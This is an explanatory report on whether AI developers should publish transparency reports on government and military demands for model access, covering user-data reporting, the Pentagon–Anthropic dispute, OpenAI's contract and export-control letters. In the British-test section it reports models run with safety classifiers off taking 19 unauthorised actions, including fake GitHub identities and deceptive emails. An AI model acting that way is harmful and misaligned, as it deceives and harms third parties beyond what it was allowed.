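# Should AI developers publish reports on government and military requests for access to their models?

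## What transparency reports are, and what AI developers publish now

A transparency report is a periodic publication in which a company counts the government demands it has received and explains how it responded. Internet and telephone companies have issued these reports since 2010, chiefly to show how often police and intelligence agencies ask for information about their customers. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now publish them too. Both are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and governments want more from them than customer records. An army may want to use a model without the developer's restrictions, an intelligence agency may want its own version, and a government may want to see a model early or hold back its release. Such requests, orders and contract conditions are demands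 for model access. It is an open question whether developers should report these as well.

Today's transparency reports grew out of concern about surveillance and censorship. New America's *Case Study #3*, a short history by a Washington think tank, describes them as usually giving totals for government requests for user data, government demands to remove content, and takedowns over intellectual property. Companies include user-data requests more consistently than any other item, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish almost nothing else about governments.

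### From a demand to a published number

Most user-data requests arrive as legal process, a formal and legally binding demand. Definitions from the software company Oracle (2026) and from Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* cover the main American kinds:

- A subpoena is a written order for information from a government agency or a grand jury; an agency can issue one without asking a judge first.
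- A search warrant comes from a judge, whom the government must first convince that a crime has probably occurred and that the data will contain evidence of it.
- A national security letter (NSL) is an FBI demand for basic customer records such as a name and address, issued without a judge and usually with a ban on revealing it.
- A FISA order is a secret demand under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which a special court oversees, and it can reach the content of messages.

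A warrant that became public in October 2025 is an example of the demands that transparency reports count. Pfefferkorn (2025) describes the case in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, was trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that carried child sexual abuse material. The administrator told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts and answers. The government included two of those exchanges in its application and obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify whoever had typed the prompts. It also sought that person's name, address, payment data and other conversations. *Forbes*, which broke the story, called it the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data.

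Under the rules that OpenAI (2026) put into effect on 1 January 2026, every agency must submit its request through an online portal. The request must name the responsible officer, list the categories of records sought, give the time period, and contain enough information to identify the account unambiguously. That last requirement can be hard to meet when a warrant starts from a prompt rather than an account name. The 2025 warrant avoided this problem because it specified long, distinctive answers that only one account was likely to have received.

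Legal review comes next, and much of it involves checking that the type of legal process is sufficient for the type of data requested. OpenAI will hand over non-content data, such as a user's name, email address and payment details, in response to a subpoena, court order or warrant. It requires a warrant or an equivalent for content, which includes the text and files its models receive and produce. Agencies outside the United States must sometimes go through a treaty or another government-to-government channel. OpenAI may disclose data without legal process in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. Microsoft's grounds for rejecting a request include missing signatures, wrong dates, excessive breadth and lack of jurisdiction. Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* describe attempts to narrow a request before objecting to it outright.

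If the request passes review, the company discloses the data. It tells the user first, unless a gag order (a legal ban on revealing the demand) forbids it or an exception applies, such as an emergency. In the 2025 case, OpenAI apparently supplied a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

The company counts the request only after this. OpenAI's definitions class the warrant as a content request, so it adds one to the content requests received and one to those for which OpenAI disclosed data. Companies follow different rules for counting accounts. OpenAI counts the accounts for which it disclosed data, while Google counts the accounts that a request specifies, whether or not it discloses anything. Google counts an account twice if it appears in both a subpoena and a later warrant, and it includes specified accounts that turn out not to exist. But it may leave out accounts that a request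 identifies by some other criterion, which could well exclude a suspect known only by a prompt. Google also records a request as answered if it produced any information, so a request that its lawyers cut down to a fraction of the original looks the same as one they met in full.

Companies usually publish transparency reports every six months. The reports count each warrant but leave out the agency's name, the crime, the prompts and the judge. Demands under US national security law appear separately, because the law lets companies give only a range for the number they receive.

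This bookkeeping is also useful inside the company. In *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice*, a paper for the Global Network Initiative (GNI), Ross (2026) argues that a company that must publish figures needs an internal system for tracking demands, and that it might otherwise track them carelessly or not at all. GNI brings technology companies, civil-society groups and academics together to work on privacy and free expression. Ross also reports that one company changed how it collects and keeps user data partly because government demands were getting broader.

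### How the practice spread

Google published the first report in 2010 and called it a "Government Requests tool". It covered requests for user data and requests to remove content. Ross notes that Google cited its commitment to GNI as one reason for publishing. New America adds two other reasons, the company's troubles with China and a wish to reform the American law on when police can obtain data from online services. Google gave the share of requests that led to disclosure only from the second half of 2010, and the number of accounts only from 2011.

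A few companies followed over the next three years, among them LinkedIn, Twitter and Microsoft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, pressed others to do the same with a scorecard that ranked companies partly on whether they published a report. In the summer of 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, disclosed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency, which badly damaged customers' trust in American companies. Within a year almost all the major online services were publishing reports, and telephone and cable companies had started to as well. New America eventually counted more than fifty American companies that published them.

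Until 2014 the US government did not allow these companies to publish any figures on national security demands. After Microsoft and others sued, the government agreed to allow some disclosure, and Congress wrote that agreement into the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015.

Reporting is now routine in the industry, but its quality varies. Ross cites Ranking Digital Rights, a group that scores companies, which found that telephone companies publish less than internet platforms and that the telephone companies' reporting has got worse over time. Many telephone companies are state-owned or depend on national licences that restrict what they may reveal. Laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act now require other kinds of transparency reports, but they less often require figures on government demands. In some companies, the compulsory reports appear to be weakening internal support for the voluntary ones.

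### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI's reports are one or two pages long. The table below draws on the reports for January–June 2024, July–December 2024 and July–December 2025, and on the headline figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* for January–June 2026. It does not cover January–June 2025. Figures in parentheses are the number of requests that led to disclosure, a count the 2026 headline figures do not include.

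| Half-year | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total received | National security demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–June 2024 | 29 (18) | 8 (6) | 0 (0) | 37 | 0–249 |
| July–Dec 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) | 71 | no figure |
| July–Dec 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) | 309 | 0–249 |
| Jan–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 | no headline figure |

The total rose elevenfold from the second half of 2024 to the first half of 2026. Pfefferkorn had predicted something like this. She argued that once investigators learn that a company holds useful records and will answer a valid demand, other agencies send demands too, as they did when police discovered that Google could search its users' queries and location histories. The figures fit her account, although growth in the number of ChatGPT users could have produced a similar rise.

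Investigators can find a good deal in AI companies' records. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a GNI discussion, points out that these companies may keep prompts, whole conversations and inferences about the user, and that people sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine (Abdalla, 2026). An AI agent connected to someone's email or browser may also have access to private messages and login details. What a government can obtain still depends on what the company chooses to store and whether it can link the data to a person.

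In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 209 of 309 requests, which covered 392 accounts when the three categories are added together. OpenAI does not separate the requests it refused from those for which it had no data, so readers cannot tell how often it refuses. Microsoft reports the two separately. For its consumer services in the same half-year, it rejected 20.6% of requests and found no data for another 13%.

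Anthropic reports far fewer requests. In the second half of 2024 it received one, for non-content data, and provided nothing. In the first half of 2025 it received none in any category. In July–December 2025 it received 2 content requests covering 8 accounts, and provided data both times. It also received 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts, and provided data in 7 cases. It received no emergency requests. Unlike OpenAI's report, Anthropic's also includes preservation requests, in which an agency asks the company to keep data while the agency seeks the legal process to obtain it. Anthropic received 7 of these, covering 29 accounts.

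The company encourages agencies to seek data directly from the customer where they can, which may lower its count. The two developers' account figures are not comparable, because Anthropic's include accounts for which it provided no data.

Anthropic reports the number of national security requests it receives as an annual range, after a one-year delay. For 2024, the latest year available, it reported between 0 and 99 letters, orders and directives, targeting between 0 and 99 accounts, so it may have received none.

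Anthropic may also be slower to publish these numbers than others. When Anthropic (2026) updated its Transparency Hub on 23 July 2026, the page had figures on banned accounts and child safety for the first half of 2026, but its newest report on government requests covered July–December 2025. Neither developer's report names the countries or agencies behind the requests. According to Ross, civil-society groups want that detail so that companies don't combine requests from authorities with very different legal powers into one statistic.

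### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The older technology companies that also build AI models report far more requests. Microsoft received 27,412 law-enforcement requests about consumer accounts in the second half of 2025, and 190 about business and other institutional customers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* counts 374,516 government requests worldwide in the first half of that year, up 16.3% from the previous half. About 81,000 of them came from the United States, and more than three-quarters of those carried a gag order. OpenAI, with 794 requests, appears to be at an early stage of the same growth.

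Google's *Global requests for user information* continues a series that began in 2010 and adds new figures every six months. Kieran Maynard's *Google User Data Requests*, a copy of the company's exported data, covers 2009 to 2025 and breaks the requests down by country and type of legal process, with separate figures for business cloud customers. It doesn't give separate figures for Gemini, Google's AI model, and Microsoft's report doesn't give them for its AI products either. Either company's total could therefore include demands for chatbot conversations that outsiders can't identify.

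Meta's report on government requests also covers only requests for user data, as its title indicates. Meta postponed the figures for July–December 2025 by half a year because it was changing its publication schedule, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, offers much less. Its law-enforcement page, now in the name of SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence), tells agencies how to submit a legal request and what it must contain, but gives no count of requests received. The company does have a document with "transparency report" in its title. In it xAI counts requests that users themselves made under California's privacy law in 2025, including 229,589 downloads of their own data, and government demands do not come into it.

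### What the reports leave out

Every line in the OpenAI and Anthropic reports on government requests concerns information about users. The reports have no line for government requests to use a model for a purpose the developer forbids, to obtain a custom version, or to weaken the safeguards (the training, filters and contract terms that stop certain uses). They also have no line for demands to hand over model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it) or to delay or restrict a release. Ross noticed part of this gap in August 2026, observing that transparency reports did not seem to cover government demands to change training data or an AI system's guardrails.

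Such demands do occur. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the US government's request, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). Two weeks earlier, a US directive had barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026). Both events fall in the half-year for which OpenAI counted 794 requests. Each affected far more people than a typical subpoena does, but neither fits any category that either company uses.

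This is partly because of how the companies define a request. Google defines a government request for user information as one in which an agency asks it to disclose information about a user, and OpenAI and Anthropic use similar definitions. OpenAI has a procedure for government demands to remove or restrict content, which must be in writing and state a legal basis, but its user-data report does not count them. Even the older reports cover informal requests poorly. Ross observes that when officials flag a post and a platform removes it under its own rules, the platform mostly does not record a government demand. Companies say that recording these cases would require them to rework their data systems.

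A request to hold back a model is even further from what these systems were built to handle. Officials can make one in conversation with a developer's executives, without naming an account or serving a subpoena, so it would not go through the portal or the legal review, or appear in the six-monthly count.

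## What governments have asked of AI developers, and how it became known

Neither developer's reports count demands for model access, but the public has learned of about a dozen such demands since 2025, nearly all from the US government. Companies or officials announced some. Others came out through leaks, court filings or a news outlet's lawsuit for government records, sometimes more than a year later.

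### Models for government customers

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War) has also used Claude Gov since March 2025. Claude Gov is a custom model, meaning a version that a developer trains or configures for a particular customer. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, announced that it was available to all three branches of government. Many of the details come from a later lawsuit, in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

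The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic can't see the scores. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Pentagon users also allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection.

The court record also includes a small, routine case from 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners so that the agency could use the model for its work. The case is in the record because government lawyers later cited it against the company.

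In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The official announcements gave little detail. More came out in September 2026, when a news site obtained over 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and to take part in simulated exercises. In return they could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

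In later versions of the contracts, the Pentagon asked the companies to deliver more items, but the government blacked out the descriptions of those items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. Officials told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, exchanged draft contract language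 by email from December.

The public knew little of this until January 2026. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum setting a general policy that every Pentagon contract for AI services must include an "any lawful use" clause. News stories in January and February, based on unnamed "people familiar with the matter", described the dispute with Anthropic.

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic executives on 24 February. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on an account of the meeting by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department,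 its partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation in his own post, which also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Anthropic replied that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its position and that it would go to court. The formal letter arrived on 4 March, and Amodei (2026) disclosed it a day later in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. He read the letter as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, a much narrower ban than the one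 in Hegseth's post.

The two sides were still negotiating. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". That email is public because Anthropic filed it in court.

### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have reached opposite results on the two designations. Anthropic filed challenges to both on 9 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

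One designation rested on section 3252 of the US military code, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally blocked the designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a hearing before designating it. The government's stated reasons were essentially those in a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

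The Pentagon made the other designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, may review it. On 8 April a panel of three judges refused to suspend the designation. The panel wrote that the "impetus" for the Pentagon's decision was Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two disputed uses (text published by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). On 25 September the panel upheld the designation two to one.

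Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour in training, and the Pentagon would need new versions. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which concerned a narrower definition of risk.

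Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law required deception or subversion, and that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If she is right, the ruling makes it riskier for the next developer to object, and most of this dispute became public because Anthropic objected.

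On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

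Meanwhile, the Pentagon went ahead with replacing Claude. By September it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers, and officials described early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### What OpenAI published about its own contract

OpenAI signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and published parts of the text the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language in the same post lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation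 or department policy requires human control. On this wording, the limit on weapons mostly restates rules the government already has, and the Pentagon can change some of those by itself.

OpenAI answered that the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published excerpt gives a version date for only one policy, a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons. Beyond the contract's wording, OpenAI also relied on running the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and keeping its engineers with security clearances involved. It argued that autonomous weapons would need models that run on the device itself.

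Critics were not satisfied, and on 2 March OpenAI added two clauses that prohibit intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement, but quoted no contract language on this. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the two sides had agreed on the changes but had not formally signed them. The Intercept (2026) asked for more of the contract that month, and a spokesperson replied with links to earlier public statements.

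OpenAI's post is evidence that a developer can publish clauses from a contract for classified work within a day of signing it. But OpenAI chose which clauses to publish, and documents released later revealed a request that it had not mentioned.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) covers that release. One document, a revised version of the 2025 contract, listed testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables and defined them as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had accepted a revision with the same number. OpenAI replied that the first document was an early draft, that it had rejected the language and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it.

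The Pentagon's account changed several times. Its lawyer first confirmed the document was the signed contract, withdrew that confirmation within hours, and days later said it was not the final version. A spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright in a separate case, had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading about Mission Models, but all the text under it is redacted.

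In both accounts, the Pentagon proposed the language. If OpenAI's version is correct, the company refused a Pentagon demand for model access, and the public knows of it because an agency released the wrong file. OpenAI's February post said the company was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards for national security work, but it did not mention that the Pentagon had asked for a model that would rarely refuse.

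Google and xAI also reached agreements for the classified networks. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the companies' contracts, and neither company answered its questions.

The Pentagon's demand may also become a general rule. In mid-2026 the government was proposing contract terms that would give it free use of every AI tool it buys, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

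### Early access and the June executive order

From April, the government increasingly made requests about models that developers had not yet released. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, before anyone outside the company could use it, and later gave government partners access. At the time, the Pentagon was defending its designation of the company in court, and Judge Lin treated the cooperation as evidence that officials did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

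On 2 June the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to HSF Kramer, under the order a developer can voluntarily give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, mainly so officials can examine its cyber capabilities. The order states that it creates no licensing or permit requirement.

The order is public, so anyone can learn that the government wants early access. Outsiders will find it harder to learn which models are affected, because the order allows officials to classify the tests that decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and leaves the decision to the director of the NSA.

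### The letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards that Anthropic had released to the public days before. The licence requirement applied to access by any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

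According to HSF Kramer, the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. It disclosed the letter the same evening. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had explained separately that they knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the technique narrow and argued that it could elicit similar abilities from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such order. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

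The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on its power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and its power to control items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had advised in three published opinions that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, lost access to Fable 5 and sued to overturn the letter.

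On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic then changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models.

Anthropic worked with the government over the letter instead of suing, and HSF Kramer suggested that other companies might get faster and better results by doing the same. That may be sound advice for a company, but if companies followed it, there would be fewer lawsuits like the one against the Pentagon, which put emails, draft terms and accounts of private meetings on the public record.

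### The request to limit GPT-5.6

The government asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch, so no customer lost a model they were already using. The press reported the request a day before OpenAI confirmed it. The earliest articles that HSF Kramer cites are from *Politico* and BeInCrypto, both dated 25 June. BeInCrypto's headline includes the word "reportedly", which suggests it was repeating another outlet's story. *Politico* is therefore the likelier source of the news, though the dates alone can't confirm this.

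OpenAI announced the limited release on 26 June. In passages that Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, OpenAI said it had previewed the models' capabilities to the government and, at the government's request, was starting with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks.

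HSF Kramer, relying on press reports, describes the officials involved only as responsible for cybersecurity and technology policy. The accounts of the request mention no legal power behind it, and OpenAI presented the arrangement as cooperation.

### A British test with safeguards off

The best-documented case outside the United States is from Britain, though its terms are unclear. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity evaluations on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the institute gave the models internet access and turned off key classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

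The institute then disclosed that the models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models had created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. So a government agency had used two developers' models with some of their safeguards off. Nolan doesn't say whether the institute asked for this access or the developers offered it. The arrangement became more widely known through a report about tests that had gone wrong.

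### The framework that the White House did not publish

On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to present the review arrangements the June order had called for. The companies agreed to them. The administration does not plan to publish the text, so the public knows about it only from Nolan's sources and other press reports.

By these accounts, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out models whose weights anyone can download. A developer may hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, in as close to its final form as possible. Officials from several agencies would review it in a high-security environment, while the developer's own staff would have limited access to it. "Trusted partners" would get the most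 powerful models early, and the list of these partners is also unpublished.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Smaller developers worried that customers would prefer models with the government's approval. Representative Lori Trahan argued that a civilian agency should do the work so that people can see and question it.

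Because of the framework, a report on model access would have to include the terms under which developers submit their models. If every leading developer routinely submits its models and nobody outside has read the terms, readers would learn little from a count of submissions alone.

### Why some demands leave less trace

Several companies faced the Pentagon's contract demand at about the same time, so their cases can be roughly compared. Anthropic refused, which led to a public ultimatum, a 59-page ruling and months of private emails entering the court record. OpenAI accepted with conditions and published selected clauses while Anthropic's dispute was in the news. Google and xAI also accepted, but much less is public about their terms. How much became public corresponded more closely to how each company reacted than to the importance of what the Pentagon asked for.

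A government demand can become known through its visible effects, even when the company complies. Fable 5 became unavailable to everyone who used it, so Anthropic had to give some explanation. A limited launch like that of GPT-5.6 also prompts questions. But if officials ask a developer to delay a model it has not announced, customers lose nothing and no public date changes. Demands about custom models are also hard to detect, because the models run on government networks and outsiders can't compare their refusals with those of the ordinary version. Even Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

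Leaks and records requests slowly fill some of these gaps. The Intercept reported on the July 2025 contracts more than a year later, and much of the text was still redacted. A conversation between an official and an executive may also leave no record to request. A company that depends on government contracts has reasons to keep quiet, and in some cases the law may forbid it to speak.

Nobody knows how many demands have never become public. Several of the cases below became public even though the company did not object, so compliance does not guarantee secrecy. But the public generally learned less about these cases, or learned it later, than when a company objected.

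| Date | Demand | What the developer did | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From March 2025 | Claude Gov for national security agencies | Supplied it | Company and agency announcement; details from court record |
| 2025 | Fewer refusals for a US health agency | Arranged it | Court record |
| July 2025 | Military prototypes from four developers | Signed contracts | Brief announcements; details from records lawsuit |
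| Autumn 2025 to February 2026 | Claude for "all lawful uses", with threats of designation and the Defense Production Act | Refused two uses | Leaks, company statement, court record |
| By February 2026 | OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" | Refused, by its own account | Records lawsuit, apparently by mistake |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI models for "all lawful purposes" on classified networks | Accepted with conditions | Company post with excerpts |
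| March 2026 | Removal of Claude from Pentagon systems as a supply chain risk | Sued | Officials' posts, company statement, court record |
| 2 June 2026 | Voluntary early access for the government | Anthropic and OpenAI previewed models | Published executive order |
| 12 June 2026 | No foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Complied and objected | Company statement; models went offline |
| June 2026 | Limited first release of GPT-5.6 | Complied | Press reports, then company announcement |
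| July 2026 | British tests with some safeguards off | Terms unclear | Institute's disclosure of unauthorised actions |
| August 2026 | Review under an unpublished framework | Agreed | Press reports based on sources |

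## Three answers: publish, keep it confidential, or leave it to law and legislatures

So far the public has learned most about the demands that companies openly resisted. A regular report would make disclosure depend less on how a company reacts, but few people have directly addressed whether developers should publish one, though GNI comes closest. Most others were arguing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic or the unpublished White House framework, so their positions on reporting must be partly inferred.

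Some people want AI companies to publish the demands they receive from governments and militaries. Some want dealings between developers and national security agencies to stay mostly confidential, with elected governments accountable for them. Others want legislatures and courts to set the rules, and think that anything a company volunteers is too partial to rely on.

### The case for publishing

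GNI's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, launched in October 2025, covers procurement and informal influence as well as binding orders. GNI asks companies to disclose such interventions where feasible and to notify affected users where local law permits.

Disclosure is one part of a longer procedure. A company that receives a demand should assess whether it is lawful, legitimate, necessary and proportionate, the tests that international human rights law applies to limits on speech and privacy. If the demand fails these tests, the company should push back or limit its compliance, if possible together with other companies and civil-society groups. In a one-page summary of the brief, written for AI safety staff, GNI adds that they should help assess demands, because a demand can affect a company's safety work. The Pentagon's proposal that OpenAI build models with "minimal refusal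 rates" is an example.

The main argument for disclosure is that people can't contest a decision they don't know about. Ross writes that transparency matters because of what others do with it. In Pakistan, the digital rights group Bolo Bhi uses company figures in lawsuits against officials who misuse their power to make demands. The Paradigm Initiative uses them for an annual comparison of digital rights across Africa. Demands for model access are harder to contest because the people they affect often can't find out about them. Legion, by contrast, could sue over the June export-control letter because it had lost a model it was using.

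Ross also cites Farieha Aziz's 2020 argument about content removal. Regulators have far more resources for flagging posts than private individuals do. Unless companies count official requests separately, including those they handle under their own rules, nobody can tell how many there are or what officials care about. The same reasoning applies to a developer that limits a launch at a government's request and describes the decision as its own policy.

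Ross points out that reporting makes companies keep proper records. This benefit may matter more for models than for user data, because a developer that had to report spoken requests would need to decide who writes them down.

The events of 2026 also suggest an argument that GNI doesn't make, which is that developers would be safer if they all published. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) wrote in June that the sanctions on Anthropic signaled to other companies that they must comply or face similar consequences. A developer that published alone would be taking a risk, but if all of them published the same categories on the same dates, no single report would look like a protest. Employees of Google and OpenAI made a similar argument about refusing the Pentagon's terms. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026), they urged their executives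 to put aside their differences and "stand together".

This protection depends on most developers joining. xAI doesn't publish even a count of user-data requests, and a government that wanted a supplier that wouldn't disclose its requests could turn to any company that hadn't joined. Even with a common format, a company that received or refused many more demands than its competitors would stand out.

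A more basic objection is that few people may read the reports. Some companies at GNI's discussion said they hear little from civil-society groups after publishing. The groups replied that they do use the reports, but many are short of money and staff and have more and more to read. Ross warns that reporting rules could create "transparency theater" if they produce information nobody can use. This might be less of a problem for reports on model access. The public knows of about a dozen demands since 2025, so a developer could describe each one in a few lines, and readers could use those descriptions more easily than a total in the hundreds.

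### What investors and employees have asked for

Shareholders have put similar requests to the large technology companies, with limited success. In June 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, faced a shareholder resolution, Proposal 11. According to PRI, a network of institutional investors, it asked the board to report on risks from gaps in the company's oversight of customer data. The report would also have covered how those gaps could let governments use Google's products for surveillance, censorship, profiling and targeting. The supporting statement criticised Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, for terms that limit the company's ability to restrict government use. It also criticised Alphabet's risk disclosures for not discussing cases in which custom contract terms increase the risk.

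More than 40 investors backed the proposal, as did Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reports that the investors wanted to know whether Google can see what governments do with its tools, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. The Anti-Defamation League and the investment adviser JLens urged a vote against it because they thought it singled out Israel.

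Alphabet opposed it too. DZRH's *Alphabet investors push for safeguards on use of its cloud, AI tech* quotes the company as saying that its disclosures "already provide meaningful transparency around government access to data" and that another report would be "duplicative". This objection is reasonable for data but not for contract terms, which Google's figures on user-data requests don't cover.

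The proposal received 6.03% of the vote. This understates its support among ordinary shareholders, because Alphabet's founders hold 52.9% of the voting power, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). If the founders voted against it and every other shareholder voted, about 13% of the remaining votes were in favour, and lower turnout would raise that share. Support was still low, and investors seem to be losing interest in AI proposals generally. Average support for them at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026.

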